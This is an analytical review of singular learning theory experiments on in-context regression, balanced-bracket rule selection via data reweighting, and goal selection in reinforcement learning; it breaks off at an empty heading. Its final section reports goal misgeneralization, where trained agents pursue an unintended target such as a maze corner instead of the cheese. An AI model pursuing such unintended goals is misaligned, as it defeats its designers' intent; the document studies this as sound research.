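The coefficient λ depends on the network's architecture, so a formula such as dMMSE or ridge has no λ of its own. Carroll and colleagues instead estimated λ at the end of training, using networks trained on few tasks to represent dMMSE and networks trained on many tasks to represent ridge. The dMMSE estimates rise with M and cross the ridge value at about the M where the temporary stage begins. For large M, the estimates settle at the value for the M = ∞ network. The difference in λ between the two solutions therefore has the predicted sign on each side of the crossing.

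However, the λ estimates for the dMMSE networks stop rising once M exceeds 32. If a network stores eight numbers for each task, λ should keep growing with M. Carroll and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that the networks may only partly implement dMMSE at larger M.

The sampler's settings may also contribute to the plateau. Lau and colleagues' theory sets the factor nβ at n/log n, which is about 8 million for the 153.6 million sequences in training. Carroll and colleagues used 30, the largest value at which the estimates stayed stable. Suppose a network stores a task's eight numbers in some form. An error of u in one number affects only one sequence in M, so it raises the average loss by about u²/M. With nβ = 30, the sampler would let that number vary by about √(M/60), which is 0.7 for M = 32 and 1.5 for M = 128. The numbers are typically about 1 in size, so at M = 128 they would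 vary by more than their own size. The sampler would then lose the stored tasks, and adding more tasks could no longer raise λ̂ in proportion. An estimate with a much larger nβ would show whether the plateau comes from the networks or the sampler, though the sampler would first have to be made stable at that setting.

The sampler also explored a wide region. Its pull toward the trained weights was very weak (γ = 0.01), and in a direction where the loss is flat, the noise alone moves a weight by about 0.35 during the 2,500 burn-in steps. It is unclear whether this region still counts as the neighborhood of one solution.

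Carroll and colleagues tested for convergence by comparing the early and late parts of each sampling run. In 22 of the 25 cases they checked, the averages of the two parts differed by less than 2 percent. The exceptions included fully trained networks with few tasks, which supply the dMMSE coefficients. If the loss of these networks was still climbing when sampling stopped, their λ̂ is too low. Correcting this would move the crossing to a smaller M but would not remove the rise.

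There was also only one training run for each M, so the curves do not show how much λ̂ varies between random starts. Results from three smaller architectures, with one or four attention heads and layers 128 or 256 units wide, partly make up for this. In each of them, the temporary ridge stage appeared, the network began to leave ridge later when M was larger, and the final losses and coefficients followed a similar pattern, so the order of events is not peculiar to one network.

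### The timing does not match numerically

Networks with larger M switched later, as predicted (see the table of steps above). The learning rate complicates this comparison because it rose steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps, and every network that left ridge began to do so in that period. A network that began to leave at step 14,700 was taking steps almost six times larger than one that began at step 2,570, so the difference in how much training they had received is larger than the step counts suggest. Panwar and colleagues' runs without a schedule show that the temporary stage itself does not depend on the warm-up.

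We can also use the free-energy formula to estimate when the switch should happen, starting with the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE. After j pairs, ridge has no information about 8 − j of the eight directions, so its expected squared error, apart from noise, is at least 8 − j. These minimum errors sum to 10 over the predictions made after four, five, six and seven pairs, by which point dMMSE has almost always identified the task if M is at most a few hundred. Averaged over all 16 predictions, these four alone give a loss gap of about 0.6.

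The gap in λ̂ is harder to estimate, but it has a rough upper bound. With nβ = 30, λ̂ is 30 times the average rise in loss. A network that always answers zero has a loss of about 8.1, so λ̂ stays below about 240 unless the sampled networks do worse. If the gap is 0.6 in loss and at most 240 in λ, the posterior should switch to dMMSE within about 3,000 sequences, which is three training steps. But the network with M = 64 began to leave ridge at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences.

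This comparison leaves out the constant terms and uses the squared error without converting it to a log-likelihood. The conversion multiplies the loss gap by 64, which makes the predicted switch even earlier. Nobody expects a network to learn either rule in three steps, so the calculation mainly shows that the number of training steps cannot be treated as even roughly equal to n. The experiment supports the direction of the switch and the order in which networks with different M make it, but not a numerical prediction of when they switch.

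### Coefficients from finished networks

The free-energy account concerns the solution the network occupies temporarily, but Carroll and colleagues measured the coefficients of finished networks. They took ridge's value from the M = ∞ network at step 150,000. A network trained on 64 tasks passes near ridge at around step 9,200, possibly with quite different weights, since many settings of the weights can give similar predictions.

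The data also differ. The formula compares two solutions on the same training distribution, but the M = ∞ network trained on unlimited tasks. A ridge solution could have a different λ when the data contain only 64 tasks. It might not be a local minimum on those data, in which case the formula would not apply to it.

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated λ̂ throughout training. They compared the curves with an earlier study of the M = ∞ case by Hoogland and colleagues, which had found that training proceeds in stages. The network first learns to predict zero for every prompt. It then begins to use the prompt, and λ̂ rises. In later stages, many weights shrink to zero and λ̂ falls, although the network's predictions on typical tasks hardly change. Carroll and colleagues call these stages collapse.

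For some of the smaller M values that show the temporary stage, λ̂ spikes at about the step where the network begins to leave ridge. λ̂ should rise like this when a network moves from a simple solution to a complex one, and here the rise is measured at the temporary state itself. For larger M values, the spike is weaker or absent. Carroll and colleagues point out that these networks leave ridge close to the collapse, when λ̂ is falling in every network, which could hide a rise. These networks still end with a higher λ̂ than the M = ∞ network.

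The collapse also casts doubt on the ridge value in the main comparison, which comes from step 150,000. If ridge's λ̂ drops late in training, that value is lower than it was when the two solutions were competing. The gap in λ between ridge and dMMSE may then have been smaller than the end-of-training estimates imply, and for M just above the crossing it could have had the opposite sign. Carroll and colleagues leave open which solutions determine the training path. They suggest finding a way to prevent the collapse, so that the change in λ̂ during the switch becomes visible.

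### Ridge stays above the threshold

dMMSE has lower loss than ridge for every finite number of tasks M, so with enough data, networks should always switch from ridge to dMMSE. But the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never left ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations in an appendix and reach no firm conclusion.

One possible explanation is capacity. A network can switch to dMMSE only if it can represent it well enough to beat ridge. Storing 362 tasks takes 2,896 numbers, which is little for a network with 2.65 million parameters, although the network also has to compare each stored task with the prompt. Larger architectures had slightly higher thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part. But the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. Panwar and colleagues' transformer has about 1.6 million parameters if it follows the usual GPT-2 layout, and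 it still moved away from ridge when trained on 2,048 tasks. It has eight layers instead of two, so depth may matter more than size, but the noise level and the training schedule also differed.

Another possible explanation is that training was too short. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks were still changing at the end, so some near the threshold might have moved further. For M = 362, the free-energy formula gives little support to this explanation. λ must lie between zero and half the number of parameters, which is 1.33 million here. Even if dMMSE had the highest possible λ and ridge had zero, a loss gap of 0.6 would put the critical sample size at about 39 million sequences, which the network reached at about step 38,000 of 150,000. By the end of training, the constant terms would have to differ by more than 60 million for the posterior to still prefer ridge, so if the network can represent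 dMMSE at all, the posterior had preferred it since long before then.

Raventós and colleagues tested the same idea by training their smaller transformers four times longer, for 2 million steps. The threshold did not move. They note that the learning rate fell toward zero in these runs, which limits how much the last steps could change the model.

They also took pairs of networks with the same starting weights, one trained on M tasks and one on unlimited tasks, averaged the two sets of weights, and measured the training loss of the result. For M above about 8,000, the averaged network did almost as well as the originals. For smaller M, its loss was much higher. This suggests that networks well above the threshold settle in the same region of parameter space as a true ridge network, while networks below it end up elsewhere. However, a straight line between two networks can cross an area of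 high loss that a curved path would avoid, so the test does not show that the regions are separate.

A third possibility is that the network loses its ability to change. Carroll and colleagues note that the threshold roughly coincides with the point where the departure from ridge would overlap with the collapse of the weights. Further change may be difficult for a network that has not begun to leave ridge by then. This fits their observation that the step of departure rises with M, and it could explain a cutoff at a finite M. But the only evidence is that the two events happen at similar times. A direct test would be to prevent the collapse and check whether the threshold moves.

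The remaining possibility is that training does not follow the Bayesian rule. Raventós and colleagues called their result non-Bayesian in-context learning, because a network above the threshold does not use the true list of tasks as its prior. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the same result may be non-Bayesian training, in which the network does not follow the posterior over its weights.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also suggests a cutoff. Its transformers, trained on sequences from K tasks, went through a temporary general stage whose length grew as 1/(7,000 − K)², which would become infinite at about 7,000 tasks. The paper presents the cutoff as a hypothesis, and the growth law is a fit to runs below it. Under the free-energy formula, the switch comes later as the loss gap shrinks, but it still happens at a finite time for any number of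 tasks. A stage that becomes infinite at a finite number of tasks therefore needs another cause, unless dMMSE becomes impossible to represent at some point.

Theories that do not use λ also predict a general rule that fades. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, find such a rule in kernel regression, which has fixed features and no internal circuits that could compete.

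## In-context linear regression: competing explanations of the same switch

Turnbull and Simon's kernel model is one of several explanations of a fading general rule that don't use λ. Other researchers explain the pattern by a race between parts of the network, by how often each task has appeared, or by a complexity measure that ignores the network's architecture. If one of these explains the pattern as well as Carroll and colleagues' tradeoff between loss and λ, the regression experiments give little reason to single out λ.

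### A race between copying and recall

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained small transformers on a classification task. They drew a fixed list of M random items, each labeled +1 or −1. A prompt shows 100 items from the list with their labels, then repeats one of them without its label. The network can copy the label from the prompt, which also works for items it never saw in training, or recall it from its weights. Copying corresponds to ridge and recall to dMMSE.

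The network learned to recall when lists were much shorter than about 10,000 items and to copy when they were much longer. Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain this switch, because Nguyen and Reddy found that feed-forward layers trained separately could memorize lists of up to 50,000 items, given enough time.

They propose instead that the attention layer learns to copy, the feed-forward layers learn to recall, and the two outputs add up. Each part learns from the error that the other leaves, so if recall removes the error first, copying never develops. The time needed to memorize grows as the list length M to the power 0.7. The time needed to learn copying does not depend on M but grows in proportion to the number of examples in the prompt. The list length at which the two times are equal should therefore grow as the number of examples to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured power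 in the transformers was 1.41. The 0.7 came from separate experiments on feed-forward layers, so the 1.43 was predicted, not fitted to the transformer results. Carroll and colleagues' explanation gives no comparable number.

Copying can fade later because recall keeps improving slowly. Once the network copies well, its loss is approximately

c e^(−w) + ½ q w²

where w is the strength of copying, c is the error that recall still leaves, and q is the strength of a penalty on large w. The best w satisfies w e^w = c/q. It is about 5.2 when c/q is 1,000, 0.57 when c/q is 1, and 0.01 when c/q is 0.01, so copying disappears as recall takes over. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and copying stays. In the full transformer, too, copying faded only when the attention layer had a stronger penalty than the feed-forward layers.

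This explanation of the fading does not apply to regression. Copying and recall can both reach almost zero loss, so the choice between them depends on a penalty. In regression, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge even without a penalty. The race may still apply. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, memorizing also slows as the number of tasks grows, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. The paper combines this race with a second threshold, which would explain why some experiments look like a race and others like a shortage of capacity.

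### How often each task has appeared

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, model a network that, for each input, chooses between two predictors. One keeps a table of labels in its weights, and its error on an input falls as that input appears more often. The other averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to items similar to the input. Its error never reaches zero if the prompt contains wrong labels, because the model limits how much weight it can give the right item.

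Suppose there are two classes and the prompt contains eight examples, one of them mislabeled. With the limit on focus set to 1, the prompt-based predictor's error is at least about 0.02. The main term in the bound on the table's error falls below that after the input has appeared about 120 times. The prompt-based predictor is therefore more accurate only while an input is rare.

A real network has no access to its error on new data, so Chan and colleagues also analyze how it could learn to choose. They use regret, the extra loss a learner accumulates compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice.

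In regression, the equivalent prediction is that a network leaves the ridge solution after a certain number of sequences per task. Carroll and colleagues' results fit this surprisingly well. For M between 16 and 256 tasks, their networks began to leave ridge after roughly 100,000 to 165,000 sequences per task. However, if we weight each step by its learning rate, the amount of training before departure grows roughly as M to the power 1.8, so the amount per task is no longer constant.

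Chan and colleagues leave open the case in which both predictors can do equally well. According to Carroll and colleagues, Singh and colleagues saw transformers drift from copying to recall in a classification task of this kind. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the network ends with a mixture of the two strategies. It also reports that the strategies help each other develop, which may be why in-context learning appears at all when another strategy eventually dominates.

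This conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the two circuits are largely independent, and it complicates the free-energy comparison. If two solutions share parts, a network may pass through one because it lies on the way to the other, even if the first solution never has the lower free energy.

### Loss against compressed size

The closest rival to the λ explanation also trades loss against complexity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied regression, classification, and a simpler task of predicting the next ball drawn from one of M urns. In each, they compared the network with a general rule and a memorizing rule. They write the log of the odds in favor of the memorizing rule after N training steps as

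η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

Here ΔL is the general rule's loss minus the memorizing rule's, and the K's are the sizes of the two rules in bits. The exponent α allows the network to learn less from later steps than from earlier ones. In effect, γN^(1−α) is the number of examples from which an ideal Bayesian learner would have learned as much. This conversion from steps to examples is fitted, and singular learning theory has no equivalent. The model predicts that the network's output is an average of the two rules' outputs, weighted by the odds.

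To measure K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each rule as a short program, added the data it needs, such as the list of training tasks, compressed the result with four standard compressors, and kept the smallest size. They intend this as an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements the rule. But experimenters normally generate random tasks from a seed, and a short program with the right seed could reproduce the list. The true Kolmogorov complexity of dMMSE would then hardly grow with M. The measured size grows because compressors cannot find the seed, so it is better read as an estimate of how much the network has to store.

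For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to 80 percent of the combinations of training time and M, and tested the formula on the rest. Across 72 settings with 11 networks each, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression. These predictions are far more precise than any Carroll and colleagues attempt. The test is not very demanding, though, because the fitting data usually include nearby checkpoints from the same training run as the held-out one. Wurgaft and colleagues also leave out the earliest part of training, when neither rule describes the network. They show that the fit gets worse without α, β or γ, but they do not test a complexity term that grows with log N.

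That version matters because the two theories differ there. In the free-energy formula, the complexity penalty λ log n grows with the amount of data. Wurgaft and colleagues count only the settings that implement a rule exactly, so their penalty is fixed and would be part of the formula's constant term. With a fixed penalty, the odds between two solutions of equal loss stay the same throughout training, so this model cannot explain a switch like grokking, which a growing penalty can allow.

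The formula also predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with M. This happened in the urn experiments, but their learning rate fell as one over the square root of the number of steps. Under that schedule, a network that needs twice as much total movement takes four times as many steps, whatever causes the switch. In the two longest runs, with 256 and 512 urns, the network also memorized more slowly than the formula predicted.

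At a constant learning rate, the networks also often stopped partway between the two rules, although the formula predicts that they would end up memorizing. Lowering the learning rate over time helped in some runs, but the benefit depended on the length of training and the warm-up. In three classification settings, the compressed sizes of the two rules were about equal for short lists, yet recall was clearly easier for the networks. Wurgaft and colleagues fixed the fit by multiplying the size of the general rule's code by five. In regression, λ̂ needed no such correction, since it was lower for dMMSE than for ridge at small M.

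They locate each network on the line between the two rules' predictions. Like Raventós and colleagues, they found that more training brings networks with many tasks (here 256 and 512) closer to ridge, but those networks also moved slowly along the line toward dMMSE. A network can do both at once because its errors unrelated to the choice between the rules also shrink. Some networks above the threshold that seem never to leave ridge may therefore be leaving it too slowly for a normal training run to show it.

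### When λ̂ falls

In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, ridge has one fixed complexity. That does not fit the late fall in λ̂ that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues observed in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a new task in every sequence, and placed a boundary between stages wherever the λ̂ curve flattened.

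| Training steps | Predictions | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | close to zero for every prompt | none described |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | the network learns to use the prompt | near the end, embeddings lose dimensions and some attention heads stop responding to the input |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | better on typical prompts, worse on unusually large inputs | many weights in the final normalization layer go to zero |
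| 126,000 to 320,000 | same trend | the collapse spreads to earlier normalization layers |
| after 320,000 | no significant change found | no significant change found |

λ̂ fell during the third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapse explains part of the fall. When a weight in the final normalization layer is zero, the output no longer depends on what the last layer writes to that dimension, so the weights that write it can vary almost freely.

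λ̂ also fell in a language model with about 3 million parameters, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In that period, the network was building the first half of its induction circuit, which continues repeated text by copying what followed the same word earlier. A falling λ̂ therefore doesn't mean that a network is losing abilities.

These results contradict the idea that networks only ever move to more complex solutions. Hoogland and colleagues note that saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks does not account for the falls in λ̂, and they call a full theoretical explanation an open problem. The free-energy formula permits a fall at equal loss, but it does not explain the delay. In the third and fourth stages, performance on typical prompts improved while λ̂ fell, so the posterior favors the later state at every n unless the constant terms oppose the change. Yet the network took 40,000 steps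 to start moving toward that state. The delay must come from the constant terms or from SGD itself.

### Changing one factor at a time

All these accounts predict that memorizing takes longer when there are more tasks, so a later switch at larger M is not evidence for one over another. Their other predictions differ more.

| Explanation | What sets the timing | Its most distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
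| Loss against λ | loss gap, λ gap, amount of data | complexity can fall while the rule stays the same |
| Loss against compressed size | loss gap, size of the task list, amount of training | the mixture of the two rules at every step and M |
| Race between circuits | learning speed of each part | the threshold grows as prompt length to the power 1.43 |
| Appearances of each task | how often a task has occurred | common tasks switch while rare ones still use the general rule |

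One useful experiment would be to round every number in the regression tasks to one decimal place, which would make the compressed task list several times smaller. The losses of ridge and dMMSE would hardly change, because the rounding is small compared with the noise. λ should hardly change either, because the network would still have to store eight numbers per task. If α, β and γ stay at the values fitted to the original tasks, the compressed-size formula predicts an earlier switch, while the other explanations predict almost no change.

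A second experiment would double the learning rate of only the feed-forward layers in Nguyen and Reddy's task, which leaves the losses, λ and the compressed sizes unchanged. If this halves the time needed to memorize, the race explanation predicts that the threshold will move to lists about 2.7 times longer. If the threshold did not move, that would be evidence against the race explanation.

Changing λ alone is harder, because λ depends on the architecture, and changing the architecture also changes the learning speed. Evidence that λ explains the switch would therefore have to come partly from ruling out the alternatives, by showing that the timing of the switch stays the same in both experiments.

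## Balanced brackets: steering which algorithm is learned by changing the data

The experiments so far estimate λ̂ while a network trains, so they cannot show what the network would have learned if λ had been different. In the bracket experiment of *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tried to change the coefficients by altering the training data to make one of two competing algorithms more complex. They then trained new networks on the altered data and checked which algorithm those networks learned.

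### Two rules that agree on every training example

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, devised the task. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Equal-Count** answers true if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nested** also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

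The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, so Equal-Count accepts it. Nested rejects it, because the first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The training data has no strings like this. Half of its 200,000 strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can reach perfect accuracy with either rule.

To find out which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings that only Equal-Count accepts and recorded the share it rejected. A network that follows Nested scores 1, and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0. They trained 270 networks with one to three layers, and all of them reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. But on the 1,000 test strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0, 28 scored 0.9 or more, and the rest fell in between.

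### What a susceptibility measures

Suppose we have samples from the posterior around a trained network, and we give one training example x slightly more weight. The posterior shifts, and so does the average of any quantity φ over it. The susceptibility of φ to x is the rate of this shift, divided by nβ. It equals a covariance over the original samples:

χₓ = −Cov[φ, ℓₓ − L]

Here ℓₓ is the loss on x and L is the average loss. Parameter settings that do worse on x than on the average example become less probable when x gets more weight. If φ is high at those settings, its average falls. One set of posterior samples is therefore enough to estimate the susceptibility to every example, without retraining.

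The idea comes from physics, and *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. A wall with one small gap divides the grid in half. At moderate temperatures, the covariance of a single spin with the total of its own half peaked at more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the spin's half can be identified from random fluctuations alone.

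In the bracket experiment, φ is the excess loss near one solution. Multiplying its posterior average by nβ gives the estimate λ̂, so *Structural Inference* (2025) describes this kind of susceptibility as a "rate of change" of λ. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that susceptibility estimates approach the true values as n grows.

### From susceptibilities to new training data

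Each training string x has two susceptibilities, χₓᴺ at the Nested solution and χₓᴱ at the Equal-Count solution. To favor Nested, Wang and Murfet ask for a change that lowers Nested's coefficient by a small amount ε and raises Equal-Count's by the same amount. To first order, the smallest reweighting that does this changes the weight of x by

ε / (ac − b²) × [(a + b) χₓᴱ − (b + c) χₓᴺ]

where a is the sum of the squared χₓᴺ over all strings, c is the same sum for χₓᴱ, and b is the sum of their products. If a = c, the change is proportional to the gap χₓᴱ − χₓᴺ.

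Wang and Murfet did not apply these weights directly. They used the gap to find suitable strings:

1. They took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, with two or three layers, and estimated the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in each.
2. They averaged the estimates over the three highest-scoring networks (about 0.91) to represent Nested, and over the three lowest-scoring (0.111, 0.001 and 0) to represent Equal-Count.
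3. They looked at the strings with the largest gaps in each direction and described what those strings had in common.
4. They generated more strings that fit each description and put them in place of randomly chosen false strings, meaning strings whose correct answer is false.

"Almost nested" strings are valid strings followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))))((`, have opening and closing bracket counts that differ by two, and their running count of opening minus closing brackets spends at least as long below zero as above it. For this second group, Wang and Murfet set aside some true strings with slightly larger count differences because they could not see a clear pattern in them.

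| | Almost Nested data | Almost Equal data |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | raise Nested's λ | raise Equal-Count's λ |
| False strings removed | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| Strings added | 18,300, two copies each | 19,000, four copies each |
| Share of such strings among the false ones | from about 0.5% to 37% | from about 3.7% to 71% |

The theory describes small changes, and these are large. By these figures, the Almost Equal data also has 8,900 more false strings than before, so the two answers are no longer quite balanced.

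### What the retrained networks learned

Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets, combining ten random initializations with ten data orders. They also estimated λ̂ on all three datasets for 15 of the original networks, each with three layers and about 153,000 parameters.

| Training data | Mean score of new networks | λ̂ of networks near Nested | λ̂ of networks near Equal-Count |
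|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Almost Nested | 0.004 | rose substantially | hardly changed |
| Almost Equal | 0.497 | fell strongly | fell less |

The Almost Nested data did what Wang and Murfet predicted. λ̂ rose only for networks near Nested, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count.

The Almost Equal data moved training toward Nested, as predicted, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet designed the data to raise λ̂ at Equal-Count, but λ̂ fell there. It fell further at Nested, so the difference in λ̂ between the two solutions still shifted in favor of Nested. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the linear approximation to hold.

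They made no numerical prediction of how many networks would switch. We also can't convert the mean scores of 0.310 and 0.497 into shares of networks that learned each rule, because a network can score anywhere between 0 and 1, and 57 of Li and colleagues' 90 three-layer networks scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The rise in the mean score is probably not due to chance. If the 100 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 0.07, although runs that share an initialization or a data order are not fully independent.

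### Reweighting may not change λ

*Patterning* assumes that both solutions have zero loss on the training data. If that were exactly true, reweighting could not change λ. Suppose the new data gives every string between c and C times its old weight, for positive constants c and C. No string's loss can be negative, so at every parameter setting the new average loss lies between c and C times the old one. The volume of settings with new loss below ε then lies between the old volumes at ε/C and ε/c. Both shrink with the same exponent as ε goes to zero, so λ stays the same. The weights are bounded in this way here because the original procedure already generated almost nested and almost equal strings, only less often.

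λ̂ can still change, because the sampler's pull toward the trained weights makes gently curved directions count for less, and reweighting changes how steep they are. With Wang and Murfet's settings (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), a direction counts almost in full only if the loss rises by much more than 2.5u² over a distance u.

The steepness of the loss around a solution affects the constant term of the free energy. If the loss in one direction depended entirely on almost nested strings, the new data would make it about 70 times steeper. That would add ½ log 70, or about 2.1, to the solution's free energy and lower its odds by a factor of about eight. The Bayesian account could therefore still explain the switch to Equal-Count, but through a term that does not grow with n.

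The trained networks have a small positive loss, so the argument applies to them only approximately. A network trained on the original data may also no longer be at a minimum on the new data. If so, the slope of the loss at that point lowers λ̂, which could partly explain why λ̂ fell for all the networks on the Almost Equal data.

The susceptibility also differs from the quantity that Wang and Murfet measured afterwards. It tracks the average of the original loss, whereas λ̂ on a new dataset uses the new loss. For example, if the loss is w² and the new data changes it to 2w², the posterior narrows and the average of w² halves, but λ remains 1/2. A susceptibility can therefore have the wrong sign for predicting the change in λ̂, even for a tiny change to the data.

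### Other effects of the new data

All the added strings are false under both rules, so the new data gives neither rule an advantage in accuracy, but the two solutions' losses could still differ. With 200,000 strings, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the free energy by 20, as much as a gap of 1.6 in λ does. The networks that represent Nested reject only about 91 percent of the test strings, so they may have a higher loss on some kinds of false string. Wang and Murfet do not compare the two solutions' losses on the new datasets.

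The added strings may also change which rule a network learns first. In `(())))`, the running count goes below zero only at the last two symbols, so a network can reject the string by checking the final count. In `))))((`, the running count is negative from the first symbol, but the final count is off by only two. Training on many almost nested strings should therefore favor accurate counting, while many almost equal strings should favor checking the running count. This explanation predicts both shifts without using λ, and the unexpected fall in λ̂ on the Almost Equal data does not contradict it.

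Li and colleagues found that, on the original data, networks can settle into Equal-Count about as soon as they fit the training data, but often settle into Nested much later. The added strings could change which rule networks end up with by speeding up or slowing down the learning of one rule, even if the posterior's preference stayed the same.

The two modified datasets moved the networks in opposite directions, so general side effects, such as repeated strings or fewer distinct ones, cannot explain both results. But Wang and Murfet did not compare their strings with near-misses chosen by hand using the two rules, or with the strings on which the networks have the highest loss. If those worked equally well, the result would not depend on susceptibilities.

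*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. The model tended to favor long, heavily formatted answers. Reweighting raised its accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on test questions where the worse answer was the longer or more formatted one. A simpler reweighting based only on answer length did far worse. This supports using susceptibilities to choose data, but the targets were losses on a benchmark, so the study does not test whether the learning coefficient λ determines which solution a network adopts. Wang and colleagues also say that their changes were too large for the linear theory to guarantee the result, so the theory gives only the direction of the change.

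In a separate experiment on a small language model, *Patterning* gave the text that drives the induction circuit zero, one, two or four times its normal weight, with four networks at each level. The circuit formed earlier at higher weights and hardly formed at zero. Varying the amount of added data in the bracket task would similarly test the size of the effect there. Estimating λ̂ at each level could also show whether the share of networks that learn Nested changes in step with the gap in λ̂.

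### The outcome before any intervention

The theory should also predict which rule networks learn by default on the original data. Wang and Murfet estimated λ̂ on this data, but they discuss only how it changed on the new data and do not use the original values to predict the mean score of 0.310.

The posterior does not easily explain why the networks learned different rules. With equal losses and constants, a gap of 1 in λ would favor the simpler rule by 200,000 to 1, so nearly all networks should learn the same rule. Odds of 2 to 1 would require a gap of about 0.06, far too small for the estimator to detect. The initialization and the data order also affect the outcome, although the posterior depends on neither. Li and colleagues found that changing one of them often moved a network's score by at least 0.1, and in the most extreme case by more than 0.9.

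Li and colleagues' other results suggest a direct test of whether λ determines the default. One-layer networks never learned Nested, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed the two-layer networks toward Nested and the three-layer networks toward Equal-Count. If λ determines the default, then with weight decay Nested should have the lower λ̂ in two-layer networks and Equal-Count should have the lower λ̂ in three-layer ones. Estimating λ̂ for both rules at both depths, before changing any data, could test this prediction.

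## From algorithms to goals: what the toy results say about goal selection

Two goals, like the two bracket rules, can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions in an environment, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward the agent collects. Two agents can collect the same reward in training and then head for different targets when the environment changes.

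### Same reward, different targets

The standard example of goal misgeneralization is a mouse in a grid maze that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the trained agent ignored it and went to the corner. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts skillfully in the new situation, but toward a target that its designer did not intend. "Goal" describes behavior here, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) attributes a goal to an agent if there is some nontrivial task on which it scores almost optimally in the new situation.

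*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes a case in which two goals have the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) in every training situation, but in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. Because the reward doesn't distinguish the two goals in training, a training procedure that may return any capable agent with optimal training behavior can return one with the wrong goal. This resembles the equal-loss case, in which the solution with the lower λ should be selected.

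If the cheese is occasionally elsewhere, the corner policy scores slightly worse, as in the unequal-loss case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with scores scaled between 0 and 1. If a fraction α of the training layouts distinguishes the two goals, a policy that always pursues the wrong one loses at most α on average, so training that stops within α of the best possible score can return that policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately do not model which policies the network is more likely to learn, which λ is supposed to predict.

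### Regret in place of loss

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free-energy formula to policies. It replaces the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the policy with parameters w.

In supervised learning the examples come from a fixed distribution, but an agent's own policy affects which trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) it experiences. To judge a candidate policy from trajectories that other policies produced, the theory weights each trajectory's regret by a ratio: its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's own probabilities cancel in this ratio. The weighted average over n trajectories, Gₙ(w), estimates the regret, and the posterior becomes

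posterior density ∝ prior × exp(−nβ Gₙ(w))

where β is an inverse temperature, equal to 1 in the basic case. This is a generalized posterior, because exp(−regret) is not the probability of any data. The unit of regret is therefore a matter of convention. Paying ten points for the cheese instead of one has the same effect on this posterior as multiplying β by ten.

The paper proves that the free energy of a small region around a local minimum of the regret is nG + λ log n plus smaller terms, as in the supervised case. One condition is that no possible trajectory earns more than the best average reward from its starting point. This rules out lucky outcomes, and it holds in deterministic environments if the network can represent an optimal policy. At a minimum that is not optimal, the proof also needs a bound on how much the regret estimates vary, which has to be checked case by case. The argument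 depends most on simple policies with high regret, which are minima of this kind, so the theorem is least certain to apply to them.

The network in the experiments also falls outside the theorem in two ways. It uses ReLU, so its regret is not an analytic function of the weights. It uses a softmax function to turn its outputs into action probabilities, which are never exactly zero, so it can approach an optimal policy but not reach one.

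### The gridworld runs

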